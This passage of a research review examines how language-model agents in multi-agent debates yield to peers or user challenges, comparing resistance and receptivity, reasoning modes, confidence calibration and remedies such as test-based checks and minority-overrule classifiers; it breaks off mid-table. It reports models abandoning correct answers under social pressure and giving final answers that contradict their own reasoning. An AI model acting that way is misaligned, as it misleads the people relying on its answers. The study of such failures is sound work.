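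One can work out whether yielding improves accuracy in a particular group from how often its majority is right. In Shu's panel of seven judges, the majority was right about 65% of the time when the first vote split four to three. Each verdict had only two options, so the minority was right about 35% of the time. A judge that knew only the vote count would do better to side with the majority. But if all three dissenters do so, the panel becomes unanimous and is still wrong about 35% of the time.

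The philosophers' advice is about how confident to be, but a vote can't express 35% confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a doctor can suspend judgement about whether surgery is best, but putting off the decision still means not operating for now. Debate prompts likewise usually require an answer, even when the evidence is evenly balanced and the reasonable attitude would be to suspend judgement.

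Models may not have beliefs. Agolli notes that a model could assert a conclusion after one prompt and call it unjustified after another without holding either view. A conclusion would count as a belief only if the model used it as a premise in further reasoning and it guided what the model does. Whether models have beliefs matters for questions about rationality but much less for the calculations, which apply to anything that gives answers with a known reliability. Thermometers have no beliefs, but in Kelly's example, when one reads 68 degrees and an equally reliable one reads 72, you should trust neither more than the other.

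Copies of a model may also disagree only because of randomness in how they pick words, whereas people who disagree have usually reasoned in different ways. In that case, a copy's dissent mainly shows that the model is uncertain, which the agent could also have learned by answering the question again itself. Even a large majority among copies shows only which answer the model tends to give.

Before calling a flip rational or irrational, an experimenter has to rule out both that the agent would have changed its answer anyway and that it treated the prompt as an instruction to agree.

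### Keeping a conclusion one judges unjustified

Agolli asks what an AI agent should do if it doubts its reasoning but still holds the conclusion. In the main example, an agent inspects a software library and correctly concludes that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. A very reliable evaluator finds no specific error but warns that investigations like this one are usually flawed. The part of the agent that judges its own work accepts the warning, yet the agent keeps its conclusion. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that one's evidence doesn't justify it.

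An obvious remedy, which Agolli calls the veto, is to make the agent withdraw every conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. The best defence of the veto is Lasonen-Aarnio's point about habits, that an agent does best to heed every warning if most are accurate and it can't tell which are misleading. But Agolli argues that an AI agent might be able to tell some accurate warnings from misleading ones even when its self-assessment can't.

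Agolli supports this with a calculation. Out of 1,000 conclusions that have received a warning, 900 rest on bad reasoning and 100 on good reasoning. The agent scores one point for keeping a good conclusion, loses one for keeping a bad one, and scores zero for withdrawing either. An internal signal, perhaps a measure of confidence, is present for 95% of the good conclusions and 5% of the bad ones.

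| Policy | Good conclusions kept | Bad conclusions kept | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdraw everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep everything | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep when the signal is present | 95 | 45 | 50 |

Agolli then gives the self-assessment a separate clue, such as the result of a fallible check. The self-assessment is now right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. But it would reject 101 conclusions that the agent keeps, and it is wrong about 57 of those, so imposing the veto would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37. The self-assessment is unreliable in these conflicts because the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, which happens mostly when the reasoning was good.

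The key premise is that an agent deciding whether to keep a conclusion can use a signal about the quality of its reasoning that it can't use when assessing itself. The evidence is indirect. Agolli cites Orgad and colleagues, who trained a classifier to detect a model's errors from its internal states. On one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 when the model judged its own answers. Agolli also cites Kumaran and colleagues, who found that a model's confidence in its answer predicts whether it will abandon that answer after contrary advice.

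These findings concern whether an answer is correct. They don't show whether the reasoning was sound, because a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. They also don't show that the signal still guides the model after a credible warning while remaining hidden from its self-assessment. Agolli acknowledges both gaps. Ni and Zou found traces of an earlier step in models that had yielded, but this doesn't fill either gap, because those models contained the information without using it to keep their answers.

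The signal would also have to separate good conclusions from bad ones very well. Bad conclusions outnumber good ones nine to one in the example, so the agent gains by following the signal only if it is more than nine times as likely to accompany a good conclusion as a bad one. There, it is 19 times as likely. If it were present for 80% of the good conclusions and 20% of the bad ones, the agent would keep 80 good and 180 bad, scoring −100, and would do better to withdraw everything. A signal as accurate as Orgad and colleagues' classifier could still help if the agent kept only conclusions with very strong readings. But if the readings for good and bad conclusions follow two overlapping bell curves with equal spread, the best possible score is about 11, compared with 50 in the example.

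Even if the premise holds, designers needn't leave the agent's decisions in conflict with its self-assessment. Agolli points out that the conflict would disappear, and the agent would still score 50, if the self-assessment could use the signal or data on how reliable the agent's decisions to keep conclusions had been. Until then, the self-assessment is useful for deciding which kept conclusions to check. In the example, 44 of the 101 that it rejects are bad, compared with one of the 39 that it approves.

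Agolli has shown that an agent could benefit from keeping a conclusion it judges unjustified, but not that any current model does. The point about conflicts doesn't depend on the hidden signal, though, and also applies to peers. A group that is right 92% of the time may be wrong in most of the cases where it would overrule a particular agent. Experimenters can check this by counting how often the group and the agent are each right on the questions where they disagree.

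## Does reasoning help models hold firm for good reasons?

Asking a model to reason before it answers usually makes it keep more of its correct answers when peers contradict it, but often makes it keep more of its wrong ones too. The best evidence that reasoning can help models both keep correct answers and give up wrong ones comes from one experiment with scripted peers, and only from questions whose answers the models could work out for themselves.

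Three measurements would show that a model holds firm for good reasons. Its resistance would rise without a fall in receptivity. It would be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, so it could tell which to defend. And it would respond more to the evidence for an answer than to the number of peers giving it. Most experiments measure only resistance, so they can't distinguish a selective model from a stubborn one. For example, if an instruction raises resistance from 75% to 85% and receptivity stays at 60%, the model has become more selective, but if receptivity drops to 40%, it has mainly become harder to persuade.

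### Instructions that trade one for the other

Hussain and Nielbo measured both rates for five methods meant to reduce conformity. Each of the 23 models in the Aarhus pool faced four peers who were wrong and, on other questions, four who were right, and it had to answer at once. These are the average results on MMLU:

| Method | What it changes in the prompt | Resistance | Receptivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
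| None | – | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| Devil's Advocate | One of the four peers gives a different wrong answer | 76.4% | 55.9% |
| Question Distillation | Tells the model to focus on the question and ignore how the peers framed their answers | 80.0% | 53.8% |
| Empowered Persona | Tells the model that it is a confident, independent expert | 79.4% | 50.1% |
| Reflection | Tells the model to reconsider the question on its own merits | 82.8% | 44.3% |
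| Anchored Reconsideration | Tells the model to change its answer only for a specific reason | 79.8% | 48.9% |

Every method raised resistance and lowered receptivity, although the gain in resistance from Devil's Advocate was within the margin of error. Reflection had the largest effect, raising resistance by 7.9 points and lowering receptivity by 15.3. On GPQA, it raised resistance by 8.3 points and lowered receptivity by 16.0. On SimpleQA, it raised resistance by more than it lowered receptivity (10.0 points versus 8.0), but the models had few correct answers to keep there.

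Hussain and Nielbo plotted resistance against receptivity and found that the methods fell close to a single downward line on each benchmark. They call this line the resistance–receptivity frontier. Each line was fitted to only six points, but the slope was also negative for 22 of the 23 models taken separately on MMLU, and for all 23 on the other two benchmarks.

Reflection made the models firmer but also, by a rough measure, less selective about when to change their answers. Without it, they corrected 59.6% of their wrong answers when peers were right and gave up 25.1% of their correct ones when peers were wrong, a difference of 34.5 points. With reflection, the difference shrank to 27.1 points.

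The instruction could still be useful where wrong majorities are common. At these rates, Reflection does more good than harm only if a correct agent faces unanimous wrong peers about twice as often as a wrong agent faces unanimous correct ones. In the earlier two-option example, with three independent and equally reliable dissenters, the agent was wrong in about 102 of 109 such disagreements, so Reflection would do far more harm than good.

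Hussain and Nielbo attribute the trade-off to the model's limited information. A model that must answer immediately has only its own inclination and its peers' claim. An instruction can change how much weight the model gives each, but it adds no information about which is right. They wrote the Anchored Reconsideration instruction specifically to avoid favouring either side, but it fell on the same trade-off line as the other instructions.

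The results without any instruction fit this explanation. Resistance fell from 74.9% on MMLU to 41.1% on GPQA and 17.8% on SimpleQA, while receptivity rose from 59.6% to 70.0% and 94.3%. It is sensible for a model to rely more on peers when its own evidence is weaker. The more accurate models, which yielded less to wrong peers on MMLU, were also somewhat less receptive to correct ones.

With these prompts, there is a trade-off between resisting bad persuasion and accepting good persuasion, but training may be able to improve both. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), models trained on examples of both kinds of persuasion improved at both skills. Models trained only to resist or only to accept overcorrected and got worse at the other.

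### Working out the answer first

For their sixth method, Hussain and Nielbo told the model to work through the question step by step before deciding, using up to 2,048 tokens. On a sample of MMLU questions, this raised resistance by 2.6 points and receptivity by 2.2. Either change could be due to chance, but no other method had raised both.

They then divided the 57 MMLU subjects into two groups. In 20 of them, such as mathematics, physics, formal logic and accounting, a person can usually derive the answer from the question and general principles. The other 37, such as history, law and anatomy, mostly require recall.

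| Subjects | Measure | Immediate answer | Reasoning first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Derivable | Resistance | 70.7% | 77.9% |
| Derivable | Receptivity | 62.9% | 72.5% |
| Recall | Resistance | 76.3% | 77.1% |
| Recall | Receptivity | 57.9% | 56.7% |

On the derivable subjects, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 12.4) and receptivity by 9.6 points (0.4 to 19.2). On the recall subjects, neither rate clearly changed. The models were initially less accurate on the derivable subjects (66.0%) than on the recall subjects (79.2%), so higher initial accuracy doesn't explain why reasoning helped more on the derivable subjects.

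Reasoning first produced the familiar trade-off on GPQA and SimpleQA. Resistance rose 4.7 points and receptivity fell 10.0 on GPQA, while resistance rose 5.9 and receptivity fell 7.3 on SimpleQA. Hussain and Nielbo explain that a derivation gives the model evidence independent of its peers, but only if the model can complete it. SimpleQA answers can't be derived. Many GPQA questions do allow a derivation, but a failed one provides no evidence for its conclusion, and these models answered only 36.9% of them correctly.

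Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects into two groups after seeing the pattern across the benchmarks, which weakens this result. In one check, a rater who knew only the written criterion grouped 56 of the 57 subjects the same way, disagreeing only about astronomy. In the other, the difference between the groups appeared in each half of the subject list. These checks show that the criterion was clear and that no handful of subjects produced the result. But both reuse the same models and benchmark, so the finding needs a test on new questions.

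The study also has no condition in which models reason without peers, so some of the 9.6 points could come from models correcting themselves. Hussain and Nielbo measured receptivity on questions chosen according to the models' immediate, single-letter answers. A model that gets a physics problem wrong when it answers immediately may well solve it when it can write out the steps, whatever its peers answer. Such self-correction is useful in a debate, but it doesn't show that reasoning made the models better at judging their peers' answers.

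The derivation also wasn't fully independent, because the peers' answers were already in the prompt when the model began to reason. Batra and colleagues found that a model can settle on a peer's answer before it writes any reasoning. Hussain and Nielbo recommend having agents derive their answers before they see their peers', but their experiment didn't test that order.

### Reasoning before the peers arrive

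Qu and colleagues used a chain-of-thought prompt that asked models to reason step by step both before and after the peers answered. The first round's reasoning stayed in the chat. When all six scripted peers were wrong, the four small models lost 36.5% of their correct answers, compared with 63.9% without reasoning. But with reasoning, they also corrected fewer of their wrong answers when the peers were right. Qu and colleagues conclude that generic reasoning prompts are not a reliable safeguard.

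They suggest that the models relied on their earlier reasoning, whether or not it was sound. This could explain why the result differs from the one from Aarhus. There, the models gave a wrong one-letter answer before doing any reasoning, so reasoning afterwards could expose the mistake. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, a model that was wrong in the first round had already reasoned its way to that answer, and it reread that reasoning while deciding whether to change its answer.

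Difficulty could explain some of the drop in corrections too. If reasoning lets a model solve the easier questions in the first round, the ones it still gets wrong are harder, and it may be less likely to accept the right answer when peers supply it. The experiment compares correction rates on two different sets of initial errors, so the drop may overstate how much reasoning itself made the models resist correction.

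A second method prompted the model to review the conversation after it had answered the peers, and revise its answer if necessary. This cut the loss of correct answers from 63.9% to 41.2%, but also corrections of wrong answers from 52.7% to 33.4%. Both rates fell by a little over a third. The models returned to their first answers more often after a harmful change than after a beneficial one, but the difference was too small to make the method selective overall.

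Soffer and colleagues found that 12 open models adopted a unanimous wrong answer in 6.7% of cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 13.3% when asked to answer directly. But the majority in this study was always wrong, so reasoning may have made the models better at recognising wrong answers, or it may have made them less willing to follow anyone.

### Models trained to reason

All of these results come from prompting models to reason. Reasoning models have also been trained in a way that rewards long chains of thought, so they may check their answers in ways that an ordinary model told to reason does not. The cleanest test is to compare the same model with its thinking mode on and off.

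Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of thinking mode in a persuasion experiment with Gemini-2.5-flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B. Thinking mode lowered the share of listeners that switched to the wrong option by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the persuader sent only its argument, and by 10.4 points when it also sent its thinking. They tested only answers that were correct at the start, so the experiment measured how well models held on to correct answers, but not whether they would give up wrong ones when given good reasons.

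More recent reasoning models also mostly hold firm, though the evidence concerns pressure from users. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine of these models 700 multiple-choice questions and challenged every correct answer eight times. The challenges ranged from "Are you sure?" to a claim that most people disagree, and two of the eight named a wrong answer.

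GPT-OSS-120B gave at least one wrong answer on 5% of the questions it had initially answered correctly, the lowest share of the nine models. The share was 13% for GPT-5.2, 40% for DeepSeek-R1 and 52% for Claude 4.5, the highest. Seven of the nine had a higher average accuracy under pressure than GPT-4o, an older model without trained reasoning, which scored 91.3%. DeepSeek-R1 (89.9%) and Claude 4.5 (86.3%) scored lower. On a score that penalises early failures most, eight of the nine beat GPT-4o by small to moderate margins.

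These models differ from GPT-4o in much more than reasoning, so the comparison can't show what reasoning contributed. But trained reasoning doesn't guarantee firmness, since Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy of all and wavered the most. The user never defended a correct answer against a model's error, so the test didn't measure whether models accept valid corrections.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared two modes of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in live groups. The agents discussed the Wason card task, which asks which of four cards one must turn over to test a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Each agent started from the answer a real person had given before a group discussion. The table gives the share of 100 groups with each outcome.

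| Outcome | Ordinary mode | Reasoning mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimous without seeing peers' messages | 31.0% | 91.0% |
| Unanimous after seeing them | 87.0% | 100.0% |
| Classic puzzle: unanimous and right | 54.0% | 84.0% |
| Classic puzzle: unanimous and wrong | 32.0% | 12.0% |
| Reworded puzzle: unanimous and right | 36.7% | 24.7% |
| Reworded puzzle: unanimous and wrong | 43.3% | 74.0% |

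Seeing peers' messages raised agreement by 56 percentage points in ordinary mode but only 9 in reasoning mode. In 91% of the reasoning groups, the agents reached the same answer separately, without any messages, which left little room for an increase. The smaller rise therefore isn't evidence that reasoning made agents resist their peers.

That answer was usually right on the classic version of the puzzle. Shao then kept the logic but replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", and the reasoning groups agreed on a wrong answer in 74% of cases. The less natural wording of the rule may have contributed. Shao didn't hide the messages in this version, so the result doesn't show how much of the error came from peers. But the results on the classic puzzle show that reasoning can make agents both less dependent on one another and more alike, which leaves no dissenter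 to correct them if their shared reasoning is wrong.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) reports a result that points the same way but is harder to interpret. Five debating copies of Qwen3-8B in thinking mode agreed almost completely on hard MMLU questions (0.983 on a scale where 1 is total agreement), compared with 0.911 for the older Qwen2.5-7B. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that stronger reasoning amplifies conformity. However, these are different models, and Qwen3-8B alone answered 87.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Agents that are usually right will usually agree, and dissenters should join a majority that is correct. To tell whether the extra agreement was a fault, we would need to know how many flips were harmful and how many were beneficial.

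Training a model to reason with peers in view has not solved the problem either. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, built a simulated quiz that measures both resistance and the correction of errors, and used it to compare prompts with several kinds of training. Reinforcement learning worked best when the model could reason freely, saw peers' answers during training and earned a reward only for being right. This gave the highest accuracy, but it also made the model more sensitive to social influence, meaning that its accuracy dropped further when peers were present. A model can still come out ahead on balance. If training raises its accuracy from 50% to 65% alone and from 48% to 60% among peers, it has become both more accurate and less robust. (These figures are invented.)

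Reasoning can also make a model get questions wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly, even with no peers involved. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) compared answers to the same questions with thinking mode on and off, and found that thinking helped on balance but turned some correct answers wrong. In some of those cases, the model reached the right conclusion in its reasoning and then gave a different final answer.

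Nobody appears to have published a test of the strongest reasoning models of late 2026 that measures both resistance and receptivity to peers. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's fill-in-the-blank test of such models measures neither.

### Evidence or head count?

If agents considered only how many others gave each answer, they would join a wrong majority as often as a correct one of the same size. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured both rates in live debates among ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each of which wrote a short rationale with its answer.

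| Test | Correct agents that joined a wrong majority | Wrong agents that joined a correct majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard MMLU subjects | 60% | 89% |
| GSM-Hard | 24% | 79% |

The agents were much more selective on the maths problems of GSM-Hard than on multiple-choice questions, which fits the idea that a calculation gives an agent something to check. Part of the gap may also come from the size of the majorities. Wrong answers to maths problems scatter over many numbers, so wrong majorities on GSM-Hard were probably smaller. Bertalanič and Fortuna didn't repeat the debates without rationales, so we can't tell from their figures how much the reasoning helped.

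Soffer and colleagues found some evidence that reasoning makes models less sensitive to irrelevant information about their peers. When models answered directly, they yielded to wrong peers from their own group about 9 percentage points more often than to wrong peers from another group. When they reasoned first, the gap shrank to 2.5 points (8.1% versus 5.6%), and neither rate differed reliably from the 6.7% for peers with no group. The arbitrary blue and green labels still had a small effect.

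Unanimous opposition still strongly influences newer models, at least on questions of value. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had models judge moral dilemmas and then read arguments from three copies of themselves, each assigned a position. The more capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, tended to hold their view when two copies opposed it and one supported it, which is an even split counting the model itself, but yielded when all three opposed it. These dilemmas have no correct answer, so yielding was not an error. Each extra opponent also brought another argument.

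### Does confidence show which answers to keep?

An agent that can't check an answer could still be selective if it were more confident when right than when wrong. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Debating agents score only a little above that. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports 0.535 in the first round and 0.606 in the second. Answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, compared with about 58% for those at 0.9 or above. Second-round confidence had a correlation of 0.69 with first-round confidence but only 0.10 with correctness.

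A model's stated confidence may not match its internal probabilities. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates, Qwen2.5-7B gave almost every answer a confidence score of at least 85 out of 100, and these scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. Weighting votes by stated confidence therefore produced nearly the same results as an ordinary vote.

Reasoning models sound more careful than other models, but there is little sign that their confidence is a better guide to which of their answers are right. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models corrected themselves in 21–55% of responses, compared with 3–15% for other models, and acknowledged uncertainty far more often. The two kinds of model scored about equally on confidence calibration. These scores come from labelling the text of the responses, so they are only indirect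 evidence of how well confidence matches accuracy.

Li and colleagues calculated confidence from token probabilities and got an AUROC of 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The scores averaged 93.5% and hardly varied. Li and colleagues attribute this to reasoning, suggesting that writing a long justification raises a model's confidence in its answer, but they didn't compare the same model with and without reasoning.

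Their formula also pushes every score toward the top because it averages over the fixed phrase "The correct answer:" as well as the chosen letter. If a model is certain of the fixed words and gives its letter a probability of 70%, the score comes out at 93%. This could explain why the scores bunch together, but not why they rank answers so poorly. The analysis covers 579 questions, almost exactly the number GPT-5.1 answered correctly at the start. It may therefore describe only that model and mainly show how well confidence predicts staying correct.

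The models flipped 9.3% of the answers in the lowest third of confidence and 6.2% of those in the highest third. Zhu and colleagues had found a similar link between confidence and flipping in smaller models facing scripted peers. But an agent that is confident in a wrong answer may defend it as firmly as it would a correct one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges' confidence followed the belief that the experiment had induced in them. The AUROC for separating correct from wrong answers by confidence was 0.83–0.89 for judges with a sound starting point. It was 0.10–0.37 for judges with an erroneous one, who were less confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones.

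Telling models how confident they were has not helped much. Li and colleagues inserted confidence scores into the conversation, a method that had stabilised ordinary models. GPT-5.1's average accuracy under challenge was 98.5% without scores, 98.3% with its real scores and 98.9% with random ones. These differences are too small to suggest that random scores help.

To be useful in a debate, confidence scores have to show which of two disagreeing agents is right. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) found that raw scores often didn't. Adjusting them to match past accuracy gave mixed results, and debates sometimes did as well without the adjustment. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* uses reinforcement learning to train agents in two separate skills, stating calibrated confidence and using a peer's, because an agent may ignore even an accurate score.

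### What debate does to confidence

Agents often become more confident as they debate, even when they are wrong. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), confidence rose by 5.5 points in discussions that ended correctly and by 10.5 points in those that ended in error, where it finished near 90%. Confidence in the second group started lower and had more room to rise, but debate still narrowed the confidence gap between correct and wrong answers by about five points.

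A model can reasonably become somewhat more confident when independent peers agree, but this doesn't justify both sides of a dispute becoming more confident. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) asked opposing debaters to estimate their chances of winning. Their average estimate rose from 72.9% to 83.3% over the debate, although two opponents' chances can't average more than 50%. When models debated copies of themselves and started from an estimate of 50%, the average still rose to 57.1%.

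*CRAwDAD* (2025) had two reasoning models debate questions about cause and effect. When one model persuaded the other, the persuaded model usually became much more confident than before. Defending an answer against criticism didn't make a model less confident, and neither model ever reported a confidence below 60%. Both were also more likely to yield to a more confident opponent, which would help only if the more confident model were more likely to be right.

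Confidence doesn't always rise. In the study of judges, hearing a debate lowered it, and deliberation with other judges restored only part of the loss. After deliberation, the confidence scores from panels of similar judges no longer separated correct answers from wrong ones better than chance (AUROC 0.44 and 0.48), while those from diverse panels still did so to some extent. Qu and colleagues found that models were slightly less confident after following unanimous peers than after changing their answer when their peers were divided. The models stated all of these confidence scores themselves, and the setups differ too much to show which pattern is typical.

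When models switch from a correct answer to a wrong one, they usually assign the wrong answer a high probability. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* examined cases in which an inserted wrong answer caused this kind of harmful flip. On average, models gave the correct answer a probability of 0.90 before the flip and the inserted one 0.06. After the flip, they gave their new wrong answer 0.92. High initial confidence offered limited protection, since models still flipped in 52–70% of cases when they had given the correct answer more than 0.99. Letting agents change their answer only when they gave the new one a probability above 0.9 would still have allowed 77% of the harmful flips.

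## How can a debate keep correct minority answers?

Checking disputed answers before the agents read one another's is the remedy with the fewest drawbacks, because the check can still change the result of a close vote and the agents can still correct each other afterwards. Remedies that only make agents less likely to change their answers, such as the anti-conformity prompts that Hussain and Nielbo tested, usually prevent corrections as well as harmful flips. A few training methods have reduced harmful flips without preventing corrections, but mostly in small models and in tests by the methods' own developers.

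### Checking before the agents talk

Suppose seven judges vote on whether a program is correct, and someone replaces one judge's vote with the result of running tests. Each side's count changes by at most one, so a 5–2 majority shrinks to 4–3 at worst and still wins. The replacement can reverse the outcome only if the vote was 4–3 and the replaced judge was one of the four.

Shu replaced one judge's vote at a time on the seven-judge panel that became almost unanimous after one round of debate. The replacement vote came from running a fixed 20% of the tests used to determine whether each program was correct. Replacing each judge in turn on 291 programs gave 2,037 substitutions for each vote. In the first vote, eight substitutions changed the panel's verdict, all from wrong to right. None changed it after either round of debate. Only two programs had 4–3 votes after the first round, and none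 did after the second.

The eight corrections involve only two programs, because replacing any of the four majority judges corrects the same verdict. The evidence that the check helps is therefore weak. Of the 600 first votes, 98 split four to three, and the substitution raised accuracy on these by 5.8 points (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 12.6). A perfect check would have raised it by about 20 points, since the majority was wrong on 35% of these programs and the replaced judge belongs to the majority four times out of seven.

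Shu also let the tests overrule narrow majorities instead of just replacing one vote. Before the debate, this corrected the panel's answers on two of the 291 programs and made no correct answers wrong. After the debate, there were no narrow majorities. Letting the tests overrule any majority at that point corrected one answer and made two correct answers wrong, although the panel was wrong about 22 programs. The sampled tests apparently missed nearly all the bugs that the panel had missed, and preserving dissent would not have made the tests catch them.

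A one-sided rule would suit this task better. A program that fails any test is incorrect by definition, so it could safely be rejected even if the panel unanimously accepted it. Passing a fifth of the tests is much weaker evidence that a program is correct.

### Overruling the majority after the debate

Most answers can't be checked by running tests. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) looked for signs in the debate that the minority is right. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks separately and then debated for two rounds. The final vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of them. Much more disagreement remained than in Shu's panel, perhaps because each model had a different role and one role called for resisting conformity.

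He and colleagues then trained a classifier on 22 features of each split debate. Ten describe how the agents behaved, such as whether the minority held its position throughout, whether it introduced new arguments, and how often other agents endorsed each side. Four describe the votes. The remaining eight are GPT-4o's ratings of each side's reasoning, made without knowing the correct answer. The classifier combines many small decision trees to estimate the probability that the minority is right. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the minority's answer replaces the majority's.

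| Method | Wrong majorities corrected | Right majorities overturned | Share of reversals that were right | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.7 points |

Each wrong reversal cancels a right one, so a method helps only if more than half of its reversals are right. GPT-4o rescued more correct minority answers than the classifier did, but its wrong reversals outnumbered its right ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o because He and colleagues used questions with known answers to adjust how readily the classifier reversed the majority, but made no such adjustment for GPT-4o.

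The 1.7-point gain is probably an overestimate, because He and colleagues chose the threshold for each benchmark that gave the best result on the same predictions they reported. A high enough threshold prevents almost all reversals, so this search was unlikely to end in a loss, and improvement on all six benchmarks is weak evidence. With one threshold for all six, the gain was 1.1 points. The baseline is the vote after debate, so the result doesn't show whether the whole procedure beats a vote on the first answers.

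The classifier did best on grade-school maths, where it made 11 correct reversals and no wrong ones. On commonsense questions it made three correct reversals and two wrong ones, although the minority was right in nearly half of the splits on those questions. Arguments about a calculation probably show more clearly who is right. On about 16% of all questions, no agent ended with the correct answer, so no rule for choosing among their answers could have helped.

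Another option is to commit to a single answer only when the evidence is strong enough. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) adds a calibrated step that returns a set of answers designed to include the correct one at a chosen rate. With a target of 95%, the sets included the correct answer 93.5–97.3% of the time across eight subjects, both before debate and after one round. A person can then check any set that has several answers. But the target is an average over all questions, so the method does not guarantee that rate on questions where the panel is unanimously wrong.

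### Telling likely conformists to be independent

Hao and colleagues tried to intervene only where conformity was likely. They used information from the first round, but not the correct answers, to predict which GPT-4o agents would adopt a peer's answer. The predictions were fairly good (AUROC 0.80). They then gave an instruction encouraging independence to the 20% of agents predicted to be most likely to switch.

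Among these agents, harmful switches to a peer's answer fell by 1.4 percentage points, beneficial ones by 2.1, and switches from one wrong answer to another by 5.5. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, well within the margin of error. The method could predict which agents would switch but not whether the switch would be a mistake. When Hao and colleagues tried to predict harmful switches directly, the AUROC dropped to 0.66.

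They also ran a version that used the answer key and considered only agents that were right at first and had kept their answer when reconsidering alone. Encouraging independence in the most at-risk fifth of these agents raised their accuracy by 14.6 points. Telling agents to hold firm therefore helps when the debate's organiser knows who is right, but the organiser normally doesn't know this.

### Hiding who said what

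A debate prompt usually labels one response as the agent's own and the rest as other agents'. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed these labels, so agents saw only a list of anonymous opinions. In their main experiment, five copies of a model debated, and each saw one peer's response.

With labels, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements on medical questions and kept its own in 19.2%. Without labels, it adopted the peer's answer in 51.2% and kept its own in 48.8%, close to what equally reliable copies should do under the equal weight view. Labels made models favor the peer's answer more, relative to their own, in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test.

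Batra and colleagues found the reverse, that agents gave extra weight to text labelled as their own. The wording of the prompts may explain the difference. In their labelled prompt, Choi and colleagues asked the agent to consider the other agents' opinions and give an updated response, which the agent could interpret as a request to move toward those opinions. Their anonymous prompt included the agent's own opinion among those to consider.

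On the medical questions, hiding the labels cut Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful flips by 64.3% and its rate of corrections by only 14.9%. Harmful flips also fell proportionally more than corrections in most other cases. But overall accuracy stayed about the same. The two rates cover only disagreements in which one agent was right and its peer wrong, and these may be too rare between copies of the same model to affect overall accuracy much.

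A correct minority probably benefits less than these figures suggest. The labels made less difference on every test when an agent faced four dissenting peers instead of one. Shu's judges also didn't know which model had written each verdict, and they were still nearly unanimous after one round.

Hiding identities could also reduce corrections if some agents know more than others. Choi and colleagues tested this by giving some agents the role of a doctor. Anonymity made agents a third less likely to adopt either the doctor's answer or a general assistant's. However, the two roles were about equally accurate, so there was no real expertise for anonymity to hide.

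### More varied answers and better confidence

Protecting dissenters doesn't help if none of them has the right answer. The method in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* samples ten answers and starts a five-agent debate with five of them, chosen to include as many distinct answers as possible. This raised the share of debates that started with at least one correct answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

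However, variety also weakens correct majorities. If seven of the ten samples are right and the other three each give a different wrong answer, the debate starts with two correct answers out of five.

The same paper tests its confidence training, which rewards agents for correct answers and for confidence scores (0 to 10) that match how often the agents are right. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks.

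| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Plain vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate with a varied start | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

On the full MMLU exam, the varied start scored more than two points below a plain vote for both models. It also used ten samples, while the vote used five. Comparing the trained agents with the vote is uneven too, because the vote came from untrained models and training on similar questions could by itself improve a model's answers. A control gave agents the varied start but trained them only to pick the best answer, with no reward for confidence. They averaged 74.0% with Qwen and 70.0% with Llama, so the confidence training seems to have added about two points for Qwen and one for Llama. In Qwen's debates, the confidence training increased corrections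 and helped agents keep correct answers.

### Training models both to resist and to accept

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* builds its training data from branching conversations. Two small models argued about trivia questions, producing several alternative replies at each turn. Each reply earned credit for being right and for every right answer that followed from it. The two models and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B were then trained to prefer the replies with more credit. The balanced version of the training used equal numbers of cases where a model should resist persuasion and cases where it should accept it. The table shows how the largest model did on new conversations.

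| Training | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% |
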